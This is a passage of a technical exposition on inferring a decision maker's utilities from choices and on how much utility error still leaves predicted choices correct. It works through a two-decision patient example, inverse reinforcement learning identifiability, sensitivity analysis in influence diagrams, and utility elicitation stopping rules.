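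The solution is to measure each new slope twice, against two segments whose slopes are already known. Suppose the first buyer's slopes on these segments are 1 and 2, and the second buyer's are 1 and 1. Each buyer also has an unknown slope on another criterion. Comparing the unknown slopes with the first segment gives the ratios 2 and 3, but the questioner can't tell which ratio belongs to which buyer. Comparing them with the second segment gives 1 and 3, again in no known order. The first buyer's unknown slope is therefore 2 or 3 by the first comparison and 2 or 6 by the second, so it must be 2. The same reasoning gives 3 for the second buyer.

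Auriau and colleagues prove that a finite number of questions is always enough to identify both functions, up to the usual scale and constants. The first pair of answers can be assigned to either person, because it doesn't matter which of them is called the first buyer. The proof requires exact, truthful answers and a questioner who chooses the questions. If people simply chose between cars on offer, each choice would give an inequality, and Auriau and colleagues note that infinitely many value functions usually fit a finite set of such comparisons. They leave open what happens with three or more people, or with curves that aren't made of straight segments.

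### What mistakes reveal

People who sometimes choose the worse option can reveal more about their utilities than people who never do. Under the logit rule, the logarithm of the ratio between two options' probabilities, known as the log-odds, is proportional to the difference in their expected utilities:

log(P(b2) / P(b1)) = α × (expected utility of b2 − expected utility of b1)

A perfect chooser shows only the sign of the difference on the right. Choice probabilities also show its size, multiplied by α.

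Suppose the patient has u = 0.6 and a choice sensitivity of α = 20. After s1, b2 is better by 0.22, so the log-odds are 4.4 and the patient chooses b2 with probability 0.988. After s2, b2 is better by only 0.04, the log-odds are 0.8 and the probability is 0.690. An observer who knows these two probabilities but neither u nor α can write

4.4 = α(0.1 + 0.2u)

0.8 = α(0.4 − 0.6u)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes α:

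5.5 = (0.1 + 0.2u) / (0.4 − 0.6u)

Solving the two equations gives u = 0.6 and α = 20, so u is now known exactly rather than only to lie between 1/3 and 2/3.

Neither equation alone is enough to determine both u and α. Log-odds of 4.4 after s1 would also fit a patient with u = 0 and α = 44, or one with u = 1 and α of about 14.7, because a strong response to a small difference in utility can produce the same log-odds as a weaker response to a larger difference.

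Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proves the general result as part of a method for measuring how closely a person or a language model follows expected utility theory. Write π for the list of an option's outcome probabilities and v for the list of utilities. For options r and s in the same menu,

log(P(r) / P(s)) = α(π_r − π_s) · v

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. The observer knows the probabilities in π_r − π_s and can measure the left side from choices. Each pair of options therefore gives one linear equation in the products of α and the utilities. With K outcomes, K − 1 independent lottery differences determine these products up to a constant. Giving the worst outcome the value 0 and the best the value 1 then separates α from the utilities.

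The patient has three outcomes, so the observer needs two independent differences. Replacing b1 with b2 changes the probabilities of the three outcomes by (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) after s1 and by (0.2, −0.6, 0.4) after s2. Neither list is a multiple of the other, so they are independent. If the second were twice the first, the log-odds after s2 would be twice the log-odds after s1 for every value of u, and the observer would learn nothing from the second equation.

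Helzner's proof also requires the menus to form a chain linked by shared lotteries, so that every lottery can be compared with a common reference. The patient's two menus share no lottery, but the calculation still works because each menu directly gives one of the two differences. The linking condition is therefore sufficient but not always necessary.

Doubling every utility and halving α leaves all choice probabilities the same, so a statement like "this patient has α = 20" has no meaning until the utility scale is fixed by agreeing on values for two outcomes. Helzner adds that this makes it risky to compare α between studies with different sets of outcomes.

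The method fails at both extremes of α. If α is 0, the patient picks each treatment half the time in every situation, whatever the utilities are. As α grows, the probabilities approach 0 or 1 and the log-odds grow without limit. Eventually the observer can see only which option is better. Between the extremes, the result holds for exact probabilities, but Helzner's simulations show that estimates from realistic amounts of data can still be poor.

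### What the result owes to the assumed errors

The observer recovered u = 0.6 because the patient really did follow the logit rule. The same two probabilities, 0.988 and 0.690, lead to other estimates under other assumptions:

| Assumption about errors | Value of u |
|---|---|
| Logit, with the same α after both results | 0.60 |
| Normally distributed (probit), with the same spread after both results | 0.59 |
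| Uniformly distributed difference in errors, with the same spread after both results | 0.53 |
| The better option is more likely, and nothing else | Anywhere from −0.5 to 2/3 |

Logit and probit nearly agree because their curves have similar shapes. The last row shows the range that the two choices at B would give if the patient never made mistakes. All the extra precision therefore comes from the assumption that links the frequency of mistakes to the size of the utility difference.

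The assumption that α is the same in both situations matters as much as the shape of the curve. For example, s2 might be upsetting news that makes patients think less clearly. A patient with u = 0.53, an α of 21.3 after s1 and an α of 10 after s2 would produce exactly the same probabilities. Allowing a separate α in each situation adds an unknown for every equation, so the observer can again infer only inequalities. Helzner explicitly assumes a single α and points out that researchers could test this assumption.

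An observer can test it by looking at more situations than the calculation needs. The patient's first decision could serve as a check, since the observer has already worked out u and α from the second. But using an earlier decision requires another assumption, about how the patient anticipates their own later mistakes. Skalse and colleagues describe two common models. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the patient plans as if every later choice will be perfect, which gives a2 a probability of 67%. In the maximal causal entropy model, the patient also values randomness in their own later choices. The choice at s2 is closer to even, so s2 becomes relatively more attractive and the probability of a2 falls to 64%. An observer who uses the wrong model could conclude that the patient is inconsistent.

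### Utilities at every step

The two-decision patient cares only about the final outcome, but in many problems the decision maker receives utility in each period. A Markov decision process represents such a problem as a repeating influence diagram. In each period, the decision maker sees the current state, takes an action, receives a utility called the reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of each later period.

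Rewards have a freedom of their own, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, known as a potential. Whenever the process moves from state s to state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, with the discounting arranged so that the two cancel. Over an endless sequence, only −Φ of the starting state is left, and no action can change where the sequence started. This operation is called potential shaping. It preserves the optimal policies in every environment, and Ng and colleagues prove that any change other than shaping and positive linear rescaling can alter the best policy in some environment.

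In the patient's case, shaping without discounting could mean adding 0.3 to their utility as soon as they see s1 and subtracting 0.3 from the utility of every outcome that follows s1. In an influence diagram, this moves a function of S from a table for S and O to a table for S alone. The two-decision example rules this out because its only utility table depends on O alone. Leaving out an arrow from S to the utility node is an assumption about the patient's preferences, and much of the identification depends on it. If the table could differ after s1 and s2, the two log-odds would depend on different sets of utilities and couldn't be combined.

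When the observer sees only one environment, even more changes to the reward go undetected. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a reward that depends on the next state. If an action can lead to two states, raising the reward for reaching one and lowering it for the other doesn't affect choices, as long as the action's average reward stays the same.

### The future or the present?

Economists use similar models to study schooling, jobs, retirement and having children. In Magnac and Thesmar's version, a person chooses among several options in each period. Each option's utility has a part that depends on the observable situation, plus a random shock that the person sees but the economist doesn't. Like the errors in the logit rule, these shocks explain why people in the same situation choose differently. The person's beliefs about what will happen next are correct.

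Magnac and Thesmar show that the economist has to assume the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the utility of one reference option in every situation, now and in the future. Given these assumptions, only one set of utilities for the remaining options fits the data, but another set fits equally well under any other discount factor, distribution or reference utilities. The choices of someone who plans ahead could therefore always have come from someone with different utilities who ignores the future completely, as Charles Manski had shown in 1993.

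For example, in the patient's first decision, the Boltzmann-rational model with α = 20 gives a2 log-odds of 0.72, because a2 leads to prospects worth 0.036 more than those of a1. A patient who never thought about the future but liked a2 itself by 0.036 more, perhaps because it is a pill and a1 is an injection, would choose it just as often. This explanation is impossible in the two-decision example only because no utility node has A as a parent.

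In a one-period problem, fixing the reference option's utility only sets a zero point, but over several periods it is a substantive assumption about preferences. If an economist studying retirement sets the utility of being retired to zero in every situation, healthy and sick retirees are equally well off by assumption. This rules out a better retirement as a reason for workers to stay healthy, so if they do take steps to stay healthy, the estimated utility of working will shift to account for their behavior.

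Economists often assume that one option is permanent, so that nobody returns from it, or that the decision problem ends on a known date. Magnac and Thesmar show that neither assumption is enough for choices to determine the utility function. Comparing two situations in which an option has the same current value but different prospects does help determine the discount factor. If people choose the option more often when its prospects are better, the difference shows how much weight they give to the future. The economist must still know the distribution of the shocks. When the number of situations is finite, the economist can't learn that distribution from choices, even by restricting the form of the utilities.

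Hidden differences between people make utilities even harder to identify. If the population contains two types of people and the economist can't tell them apart, the choice probabilities of one type could be almost anything. Magnac and Thesmar can identify the utilities only with extra assumptions, such as that a person's type adds a constant to their utility and stops mattering after a certain date. They must also know the share of each type. Auriau and colleagues could separate their two car buyers without such assumptions because they received exact answers to questions they chose themselves.

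### A second environment

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the rewards that fit a given policy when choices follow the maximal causal entropy model. Let P(a|s) be the probability of action a in state s. The observer can pick any function V, which says how good it is to be in each state, and there is exactly one reward function that produces both V and the observed choices:

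reward(s, a) = (1/α) log P(a|s) + V(s) − γ × (average of V over the states that a may lead to)

Choices show how attractive an action is overall, but not how much of this comes from the immediate reward and how much from where the action leads. For example, with 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to determine. The choice probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so they supply only 30 independent numbers. This leaves 10 values undetermined, one for each state.

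Many algorithms fill this gap with an unstated assumption. Cao and colleagues point out that a popular family of inverse reinforcement learning methods in effect treats V as constant, which amounts to assuming the decision maker is short-sighted.

A second environment can separate the present from the future. Go back to the patient who might like a2 for itself or for its prospects. Let c be the direct liking for a2, and let γ be the weight on the future. Reaching s1 is worth 0.08 more than reaching s2, so the log-odds of a2 are

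20 × (c + 0.08γ × the amount by which a2 raises the chance of s1)

In the original example, a2 raises this chance by 0.45, and log-odds of 0.72 fit both c = 0.036 with γ = 0 and c = 0 with γ = 1. Suppose the same patient visits another clinic, where the chance of s1 is 0.3 after either treatment, so the second term disappears. If the patient still picks a2 67% of the time, they like the treatment itself, but if they pick it half the time, they only cared about its effect on the chance of s1. A rate in between shows how much each reason contributes.

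Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider two decision makers with the same rewards but different transition probabilities or discount factors, all known to the observer. If the two problems differ enough, the decision makers' choices identify the reward function up to a constant. With 10 states and 4 actions, comparing the two policies gives 40 equations for 20 unknown state values. Some of these equations may be redundant, so the actions must affect the next state in sufficiently varied ways.

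Even when the result applies, it is fragile if the two environments are similar. If a2 raised the chance of s1 by 0.44 at the other clinic, the patient's log-odds there would differ from those at the first clinic by at most 0.016. A small error in measuring either probability would obscure that difference and could easily lead to the wrong explanation.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers three decision makers, and also two who act in the same environment and differ only in how they discount the future. Lazzati and Metelli show that several environments also reduce ambiguity about attitudes to risk. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the observer chooses the environments. The paper distinguishes representational ambiguity, which is superficial, from experimental ambiguity,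 which well-chosen environments can remove. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

All these results assume that the rewards stay the same when the environment changes. This assumption is plausible for one patient at two clinics a week apart, though it fails if the patient dislikes the second clinic for reasons the model leaves out. It is less plausible for two different people.

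One environment can be enough when the problem has a deadline and the rewards are the same in every period. People behave differently as the deadline approaches, so each number of remaining periods works like a new environment. Cao and colleagues show that the resulting choices can identify the rewards up to a constant, as long as the observer knows the utility of each final state and the actions lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states. In one of their examples, with three states, seven periods are enough.

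Assuming that rewards depend only on the state, not the action, can also help, but not always. For example, suppose a sailor spends every other day in port and the days between at sea, whatever they decide to do. Adding 1 to the reward of every state in port and subtracting 1/γ from the reward of every state at sea doesn't change which choices are best, because the discounted loss tomorrow exactly cancels the gain today. So no record of the sailor's choices, however long, could show whether they prefer the port or the sea.

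## How accurate must the utilities be for the predicted choice to be right?

Estimates of someone's utilities can be wrong and still predict their choice, as long as the errors don't make a different option rank highest. The errors can be larger when the best option is much better than the alternatives, or when the choice has little effect on the probabilities of the outcomes whose utilities are wrong.

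### The gap condition

Take the best option and one of its rivals. Let p_i be the probability of outcome i under the best option and q_i its probability under the rival. The outcome's true utility is v_i, and the observer's estimate is v_i + e_i, where e_i is the error. The observer then estimates the best option's advantage as

Σ (p_i − q_i)(v_i + e_i) = Σ (p_i − q_i)v_i + Σ (p_i − q_i)e_i

The first sum on the right is the true expected-utility gap, and the second is the effect of the errors. The observer ranks the two options correctly as long as the total is positive, which means

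Σ (q_i − p_i)e_i < expected-utility gap

If this gap condition holds for every rival, the prediction is right.

An error in an outcome's utility doesn't affect the predicted choice if the outcome is equally likely under both options. Nor does adding the same error to every utility, because the differences between the two options' probabilities sum to zero. The worst errors overrate outcomes that are more likely under the rival option and underrate outcomes that are more likely under the best option.

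In the two-decision example, only u can be wrong, because the normalised scale fixes the other two utilities. With a true u of 0.6, the condition gives these tolerances:

| Choice | Expected-utility gap | Rival's chance of partial recovery minus the best option's | Estimates of u that predict it correctly | Error tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b2 after s1 | 0.22 | −0.2 | Above −0.5 | Any that keeps u between 0 and 1 |
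| b2 after s2 | 0.04 | 0.6 | Below 2/3 | 0.067 upwards |
| a2 | 0.036 | −0.135 | 1/3 to 1 | 0.267 downwards, 0.4 upwards |

A prediction can be robust even when the gap is small. The choice of a2 has the smallest gap, but its prediction stays correct under an error in u at least four times as large as the prediction after s2 can withstand. Switching from a2 to a1 changes the chance of partial recovery by only 13.5 percentage points, so an error in u has little effect on the comparison, while switching from b2 to b1 after s2 changes that chance by 60 points.

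The estimate of u has an upper limit for predicting a2 because the observer also uses it to predict the second treatment. Once the estimate passes 2/3, the observer expects the patient to take b1 after s2. The estimated advantage of a2 is then 0.135 × (1 − u), which falls to zero at u = 1. If the observer always assumed b2 as the later choice, overestimating u would never change the prediction of a2.

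A less accurate estimate of u can predict an early decision correctly when a more accurate one doesn't. Patients with u = 0.2 and u = 1.2 both take a1 first. If the true value is 0.2, an estimate of 1.2 therefore predicts the first treatment correctly, but an estimate of 0.5 doesn't. This can't happen when predicting a whole strategy, because every strategy's expected utility is linear in u, so the values of u that make a given strategy optimal always form a single interval.

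### What each kind of prediction needs

The gap condition is about predicting the right option. For an observer who wants to predict choice probabilities, the gap offers no protection. Under the logit rule, the error in the predicted log-odds is

α × Σ (p_i − q_i)e_i

This is the same sum as before, multiplied by the choice sensitivity, and any value other than zero shifts the prediction. With α = 20, an estimate of 0.7 lowers the log-odds of b2 after s2 from 0.8 to −0.4, which reduces the predicted probability from 0.69 to 0.40. After s1, the same estimate raises the log-odds from 4.4 to 4.8, but the probability rises only from 0.988 to 0.992 because the patient was already almost certain to take b2.

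Regret is much less sensitive to errors in the estimate. As we saw earlier, acting on an estimate of 0.7 gives the patient a regret of 0.04 after s2 but only 0.01 over the whole strategy. The regret over the whole strategy stays at 0.01 for every estimate between 2/3 and 1, because they all lead to the same strategy.

The tolerances for the three kinds of prediction differ by more than a factor of ten:

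| What the observer needs | Estimates of u that are good enough | Error tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| The right option in every situation | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.267 downwards, 0.067 upwards |
| The probability of b2 after s2 to within 5 percentage points, with α = 20 | 0.58 to 0.62 | About 0.02 either way |
| Regret of at most 0.02 over the whole strategy | 1/3 to 1 | 0.267 downwards, 0.4 upwards |

If a regret of 0.04 is acceptable, the observer only needs to know that u lies between 0 and 1. The worst strategy that an estimate in this range can produce is a1 followed by b2, which has a regret of 0.036 for this patient.

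### How much a wrong prediction can cost

The gap condition also limits the regret in problems of any size. Suppose no utility estimate is off by more than ε. If the observer predicts the wrong option, the gap condition has failed for that option, so

regret = expected-utility gap ≤ Σ (q_i − p_i)e_i ≤ ε × Σ |q_i − p_i| ≤ 2ε

The last step holds because each set of probabilities sums to 1, so the absolute differences between them can't sum to more than 2.

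The proof also works if p_i and q_i are the outcome probabilities of two whole strategies. So if every utility is off by at most ε, the chosen strategy's true expected utility is at most 2ε below that of the best strategy, however many decisions and outcomes the problem has. In a diagram with several utility tables, ε must bound the error in their sum.

The regret from a prediction can reach the full 2ε. Suppose someone's true utilities are 0.55 for tea and 0.45 for coffee, and the observer estimates both at 0.5. Each estimate is off by ε = 0.05. If the observer breaks the tie in favour of coffee, the regret is 0.1.

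The regret is usually far below the bound. For the estimate of 0.7, the error is 0.1 and the bound is 0.2, twenty times the actual regret of 0.01. Only u is wrong, which allows a tighter bound. The patient has a partial recovery with probability 0.475 under the predicted strategy and 0.325 under the best one. These probabilities differ by 0.15, so the regret can't exceed 0.15 × 0.1, or 0.015.

Read in the other direction, the inequality guarantees a correct prediction whenever the gap is larger than 2ε.

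### Computing the admissible range

The gap depends on the true utilities, which the observer doesn't know. But the thresholds at 1/3 and 2/3 are the same for every patient, so the observer can calculate the admissible range around the estimate instead. If the true value lies in that range, the predicted strategy is right. For example, an estimate of 0.5 that could be off by 0.1 still gives the right prediction. If the estimate is 0.6, the same error could make the prediction wrong, because the true value might be as high as 0.7, above the 2/3 threshold.

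Decision analysts have long calculated such ranges for a different purpose, which is to find the numbers that deserve more care in a diagram built from a client's stated utilities. Nielsen and Jensen (2003), in *Sensitivity analysis in influence diagrams*, proposed a general algorithm for testing how a solution responds to changes in one utility or probability, or in several at once. *Methods for Analyzing Decision Problems*, a chapter in Jensen and Nielsen's 2007 textbook, explains the approach and distinguishes value sensitivity from decision sensitivity. Raising the patient's u from 0.6 to 0.65 raises the expected utility of the best strategy from 0.72 to about 0.736 but changes none of the choices, so there is value sensitivity over that interval but no decision sensitivity.

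The procedure works backwards from the last decision, as in solving a diagram. For each decision, it finds the interval of parameter values over which the current policy stays optimal. The admissible range for the strategy is the overlap of these intervals, which for the patient is again 1/3 to 2/3.

Expected utility is linear in a utility parameter, so two points determine it. The analyst can therefore find every limit by solving the diagram once more with a different value inside the range. At u = 0.6, b2 leads b1 by 0.04 after s2, and at u = 0.5 it leads by 0.1. The lead shrinks by 0.06 for every 0.1 added to u and reaches zero at u = 2/3. With n unknown utilities, n extra solutions are enough. A probability needs three extra solutions, because expected utility is then a ratio of two linear functions.

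The chapter applies this to an oil driller who can pay $5,000 for a test before deciding whether to drill. Drilling costs $60,000, a good hole brings in $260,000, and the chance of a good hole is 0.2. The test detects every good hole but also gives a positive result for 5% of bad ones. The driller's best strategy is to test and drill only if the result is positive. Testing is worth $32,600 if the net gain from a good hole is $200,000 and $22,600 if it is $150,000, so it stops being worthwhile when the net gain falls to $37,000. Considered on its own, the policy of drilling only after a positive result is optimal for net gains from $12,000 to $240,000, so the whole strategy's admissible range is $37,000 to $240,000.

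#### Situations that never arise

The driller's observable behaviour is the same for every net gain above $37,000, so an observer predicting it can ignore the upper limit. Above $240,000, drilling without a test would be better than walking away, but a driller who tests never faces that choice. Testing remains the better plan however large the gain is, because it costs $5,000 and saves an average of $45,600 by avoiding bad holes.

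Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2008), in *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits*, build this distinction into their algorithm. A decision circuit is a network of additions, multiplications and maximisations that computes the value of an influence diagram. An upward pass through the circuit finds the best strategy, and a downward pass finds derivatives, which show how fast expected utility changes with each parameter. When there is a single decision, they calculate how far a parameter can move before a rival overtakes the best option:

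admissible change = expected-utility gap / difference between the two slopes

This is the gap condition for one parameter. For b2 after s2, the gap is 0.04 and the slopes are 0.1 and 0.7, so u can rise by 0.04 / (0.7 − 0.1), or about 0.067.

With several decisions, the number of rival strategies can be huge, so the algorithm checks each choice separately and keeps the others fixed. Checking only the situations that can arise under the current strategy gives a weak interval, outside which the strategy is certainly no longer optimal. Checking every situation gives a tight interval, inside which the strategy is certainly still optimal. For values inside the weak interval but outside the tight one, the algorithm can't determine whether the strategy is optimal. For the driller, the tight interval is $37,000 to $240,000, and the weak one has no upper limit.

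Bhattacharjya and Shachter test the algorithm on a friend who can buy a weather report before deciding whether to bring an umbrella. The chance of sun is 0.6, and the friend's strategy stays optimal as long as that chance is between 0.44 and 0.84. The tight interval is 0.44 to 0.67 and the weak one is 0.44 to 0.89. For the report's reliability on rainy days, both intervals are 0.57 to 1, which matches the true range exactly. These parameters are probabilities, but the same calculation works for utilities because the circuit represents each utility as the probability of a best outcome.

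The algorithm's advantage is that it covers all parameters at once. Bhattacharjya and Shachter recommend using it to find the critical parameters, then solving the diagram repeatedly with different values, in a binary search, to find their exact limits. In *Three New Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Influence Diagrams*, they use the same derivatives to study changes in risk aversion, which alter many utilities together.

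### Errors in several utilities at once

Checking parameters one at a time can make a prediction look more reliable than it is. In the oil example, the driller's strategy is still best if the net gain from a good hole drops to $100,000, or if the chance of a good hole drops to 0.06. If both happen, the test is no longer worth its price, and the driller should neither test nor drill.

The direction of the errors also matters. Coupe (2000), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision-Theoretic Networks*, studied a model of treatment for a 92-year-old patient with cancer of the oesophagus. Giving no treatment has the highest expected utility, 0.6, compared with 0.567 for a tube to keep the oesophagus open and 0.495 for surgery. The 0.6 is the estimated utility of the patient's condition staying as it is, which is the outcome without treatment. If this estimate falls below 0.54, the tube becomes the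 best option.

Coupe then lets a second utility vary, that of the same life expectancy with easier swallowing, which starts at 0.8. Lowering the first utility by 0.048 and raising the second by 0.025 is enough to change the recommendation. Coupe's formulas also show how much depends on whether the errors go in the same direction:

| Errors in the two utilities | Size needed to change the recommendation |
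|---|---|
| First too high, second too low, by the same amount | 0.04 |
| Only the first too high | 0.06 |
| Both too high by the same amount | 0.13 |

In the last case the errors partly cancel, because lowering both utilities makes both the tube and no treatment less attractive. Coupe points out that changing one or two utilities and holding the rest fixed isn't very realistic, since the outcomes are closely related. Someone who undervalues one state with an unchanged life expectancy probably undervalues similar states too. If so, the tolerance may be larger than the figures for single utilities.

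An additive utility function captures some of these connections. Coupe's version scores life expectancy, swallowing and displacement of the tube separately, then combines the scores with weights of 0.75, 0.24 and 0.01. An error in one score affects every outcome that shares the feature, and it still changes expected utility linearly. But an error in a score and an error in a weight multiply each other, so the analyst can't judge their joint effect by varying them one at a time.

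#### Replacing numbers with intervals

A more cautious method lets every number vary at once. In *Evaluating Interval-Valued Influence Diagrams*, Cabañas, Antonucci and colleagues (2016) replace the probabilities and utilities in a diagram with intervals. Solving the diagram then takes roughly twice the arithmetic, plus some linear programming for more accurate results. Each option gets a range of possible expected utilities, and the method rejects an option only if its highest value is below another option's lowest.

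If a single option remains, the prediction is safe, because that option is best for every combination of values in the intervals. But the method can leave several options when only one of them could be best. Suppose the observer knows the patient's u to within ε of 0.6. After s2, b2 is worth at least 0.66 − 0.1ε and b1 at most 0.62 + 0.7ε, so the method singles out b2 only when ε is below 0.05, although the true tolerance is 0.067. For the first treatment, it singles out a2 only up to about 0.068, although the true tolerance is 0.267. The gap arises because the method uses a low u to value a2 and a high u to value a1, though the patient has only one u.

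Cabañas and colleagues describe a model's robustness with two values of ε. The critical level is the largest value for which the method still gives a single option in every situation, and the failure level is the smallest for which it can't exclude any option. They use another version of the oil problem, in which a dry well loses 70, a wet one gains 50, a soaking one gains 200 and the test costs 10. For the probabilities of the test results, the critical level is 0.0082 and the failure level is 0.3749. For the probabilities of oil, the critical level is 0.0089 and the failure level is 0.7499.

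The critical levels are so low because the first decision is close: testing is worth 22.5, and drilling without a test is worth 20. The critical levels concern probabilities, but the gap condition also gives a tolerance for utilities. The two plans differ by the cost of the test and by what happens after a bad result, which has probability 0.41. If every entry in both utility tables can be off by ε, the worst combination of errors changes the comparison by 2.82ε. These errors therefore can't change the predicted choice while ε is below about 0.89, which is a third of a percent of the distance between the worst and best drilling results.

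In tests on nine diagrams, including models of appendicitis and jaundice, Cabañas and colleagues found that imprecise probabilities seemed to widen the range of expected utility more than imprecise utilities did. But ε measures different things in the two cases, so this doesn't mean that utilities need less care. In the oil problem, an ε of 0.01 changes a utility by 0.01, while the same ε applied to probabilities can move 1% of the probability from a gain of 200 to a loss of 70.

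### When to stop asking

Someone who can ask questions about utilities doesn't have to guard against every possible error. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, stop asking questions once the expected loss from the remaining uncertainty is small enough. They start with a probability distribution over the person's utilities, based on other people's answers, and recommend the strategy that is best for the average utilities. To estimate the expected loss, they draw many utility functions from the distribution, find the best strategy for each, and average how much worse the recommended strategy is.

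If the loss is above a chosen threshold, the program asks the standard gamble question, with a stated chance of success, that is expected to improve the decision most. It then uses the answer to update the distribution. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, when the utilities are independent, the best chance of success to ask about is always one at which two strategies tie, so the program needs to consider only a limited number of questions.

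In the two-decision example, suppose every u between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first. The average u is 0.5, so the program recommends a2 and then b2 after either result. The expected loss is 0.016, so with a threshold of 0.02 the program wouldn't ask any questions. With a threshold of 0.01, its best question is whether the patient would prefer a guaranteed partial recovery to a 51% chance of full recovery and a 49% chance of none.

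A patient with u = 0.6 prefers the certain recovery, which leaves values of u between 0.51 and 1. The average is now about 0.75, so the program recommends b1 after s2. The expected loss is only 0.004, and the program stops. For this patient, the new recommendation is worse than the old one by 0.01.

The example also shows why this rule suits an adviser better than someone who wants to predict choices. When the program stops, there is still a 32% chance that the patient would take b2 after s2. To predict the choice, the observer would need to continue until the probability of a wrong prediction was small.

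Chajewska and colleagues tested the method on the prenatal testing problem described earlier, using the utilities of 51 pregnant women. They used two thresholds, and the averages varied with the mother's age:

| Threshold | Average number of questions | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Stricter | 5.9–9.0 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

No one needed more than 16 questions. The questions were also fairly easy to answer, because the stated chance was usually far from the chance at which the woman would be indifferent. That distance averaged 0.41 for the first question and 0.21 over 20 questions. The program usually overestimated the loss, so it tended to ask too many questions.

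A loss of 0.28 is large on a scale from 0 to 1, and a rule based on expected loss can't prevent it. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, instead choose questions that reduce the largest regret the person could suffer. This requires only limits on the utilities, not a distribution over them. Before any questions, the best recommendation by this standard is again a2 followed by b2. Its largest possible regret is 0.05, for a patient who values partial recovery as much as full recovery. That is three times the expected loss, so an adviser who wanted to keep the largest regret below 0.02 would have to ask about u, even though the expected loss was already below that.

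## How does the required accuracy depend on the structure of the decision problem?

In the two-decision example, the prediction after s2 fails if the estimate of u is 0.067 too high, while the prediction after s1 holds for any u between 0 and 1. This difference comes from the probabilities, but the structure of a problem also makes some choices easier to predict than others, and sometimes we can tell which from the graph alone.

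### Utilities that a decision can't affect

Someone predicting whether the oil driller will drill after a test doesn't need to know how much the driller minded paying for it. The $5,000 has been spent either way, so an error in estimating how much the driller minded changes the values of drilling and not drilling by the same amount. The cost does matter for predicting whether the driller will test at all, but a rough estimate is enough. Testing is worth $32,600 after subtracting its cost, and not testing is worth $0, so the driller would test at any price below $37,600.

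A utility table is relevant to a decision if changing the table could change which option is best. *Methods for Analyzing Decision Problems* proves that a table is relevant to the last decision exactly when a directed path leads from the decision to the table. For an earlier decision, the analyst first replaces the later decisions with chance nodes, as when solving the diagram, and then looks for such a path. In the oil problem, testing cannot change how much oil is in the ground, but it affects the test result, which affects whether the driller drills, which affects the payoff. An observer therefore needs the drilling payoffs to predict whether the driller will test.

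*Welldefined Decision Scenarios* (Nielsen and Jensen, 1999) shows with a series of small diagrams that relevance can pass through several decisions. One diagram has roughly the same structure as this medical problem. A patient chooses one of two hospitals, then either a scan or a blood test, then a treatment. At one hospital only the scan is informative, and at the other only the blood test is. How much the patient dislikes scans can therefore affect the choice of hospital, even though scans are equally unpleasant at both.

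Early decisions tend to depend on more tables than late ones. The textbook chapter works through a diagram with four decisions (D1 to D4), four utility tables (V1 to V4) and several observations:

| Decision | Relevant tables | What the best option can depend on | Gap that guarantees a correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | V1, V2, V3, V4 | Observation B | More than 8ε |
| D2 | V4 | Observation E | More than 2ε |
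| D3 | V2, V3 | Observation F | More than 4ε |
| D4 | V4 | Observation G and decision D2 | More than 2ε |

The last column gives worst cases, assuming that every entry in every table can be off by up to ε. Each relevant table can then distort the comparison between two options by up to 2ε. If the errors in the four tables are independent and similar in size, they partly cancel, and the typical total error is twice that of one table, not four times.

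A path in the graph means only that a table would matter for some set of probabilities and utilities, not that it matters much. For example, the patient's utility table is downstream of B, yet after s1 every u between 0 and 1 leads to the same choice.

### Observations that change nothing

The observer only has to predict choices for situations that differ in the relevant past. In the chapter's poker example, a player changes cards twice and then decides whether to call or fold. A full policy for the last decision would cover 165,888 combinations of earlier hands, discards and observations. But once the player knows their final hand, their earlier hands and discards give no further information about the opponent. Only the final hand and the opponent's two card changes matter, which leaves 96 situations.

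A small change in the rules can make an earlier decision relevant again. *Probabilistic decision graphs for optimization under uncertainty* (Jensen and Nielsen, 2013) describes a version of the game in which the opponent sees how many cards the player changes before deciding whether to call. If the player changed none, which suggests a strong hand, and the opponent called anyway, the opponent's hand is probably strong too. The player should therefore take their own second card change into account.

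Each extra situation has its own expected-utility gap, so an observer who wants to predict the whole strategy needs utilities accurate enough for the situation that tolerates the least error. Leaving out observations that can't change the best choice therefore helps. Nielsen and Jensen found that an existing algorithm kept some of these, because it counted utility tables that affect how much a decision is worth but not which option is best.

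### Trade-offs between utility tables

With several utility tables, the observer has to know how much each counts relative to the others. Suppose a treatment raises the probability of recovery by g. Recovery is worth H to the patient, and the treatment costs them c in side effects, time and money. They accept it if

gH > c, or equivalently c/H < g

Only the ratio c/H matters. An observer who overestimates both c and H by 50% still predicts every choice correctly.

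The tolerance shrinks as the ratio approaches the threshold. If the treatment raises the probability of recovery by 0.2, then:

| True c/H | Expected-utility gap, with H = 1 | Overestimate of c/H that leaves the prediction right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | Less than 300% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | Less than 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | Less than 33% |
| 0.19 | 0.01 | Less than 5% |

Smaller errors in c and H are enough to reach the threshold when they go in opposite directions. For example, if the true ratio is 0.15, overestimating c by 14% and underestimating H by 14% is enough.

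The same estimate can predict choices well over a range of treatments. If the true ratio is 0.15 and the estimate is 0.17, the observer is wrong only about treatments that raise the probability of recovery by between 0.15 and 0.17. If this increase, g, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, then 4% of the predictions are wrong. The average regret is only 0.0004 per decision, because the observer makes mistakes only when the options are almost equally good. Doubling the error in the ratio doubles the share of wrong predictions and quadruples the average regret.

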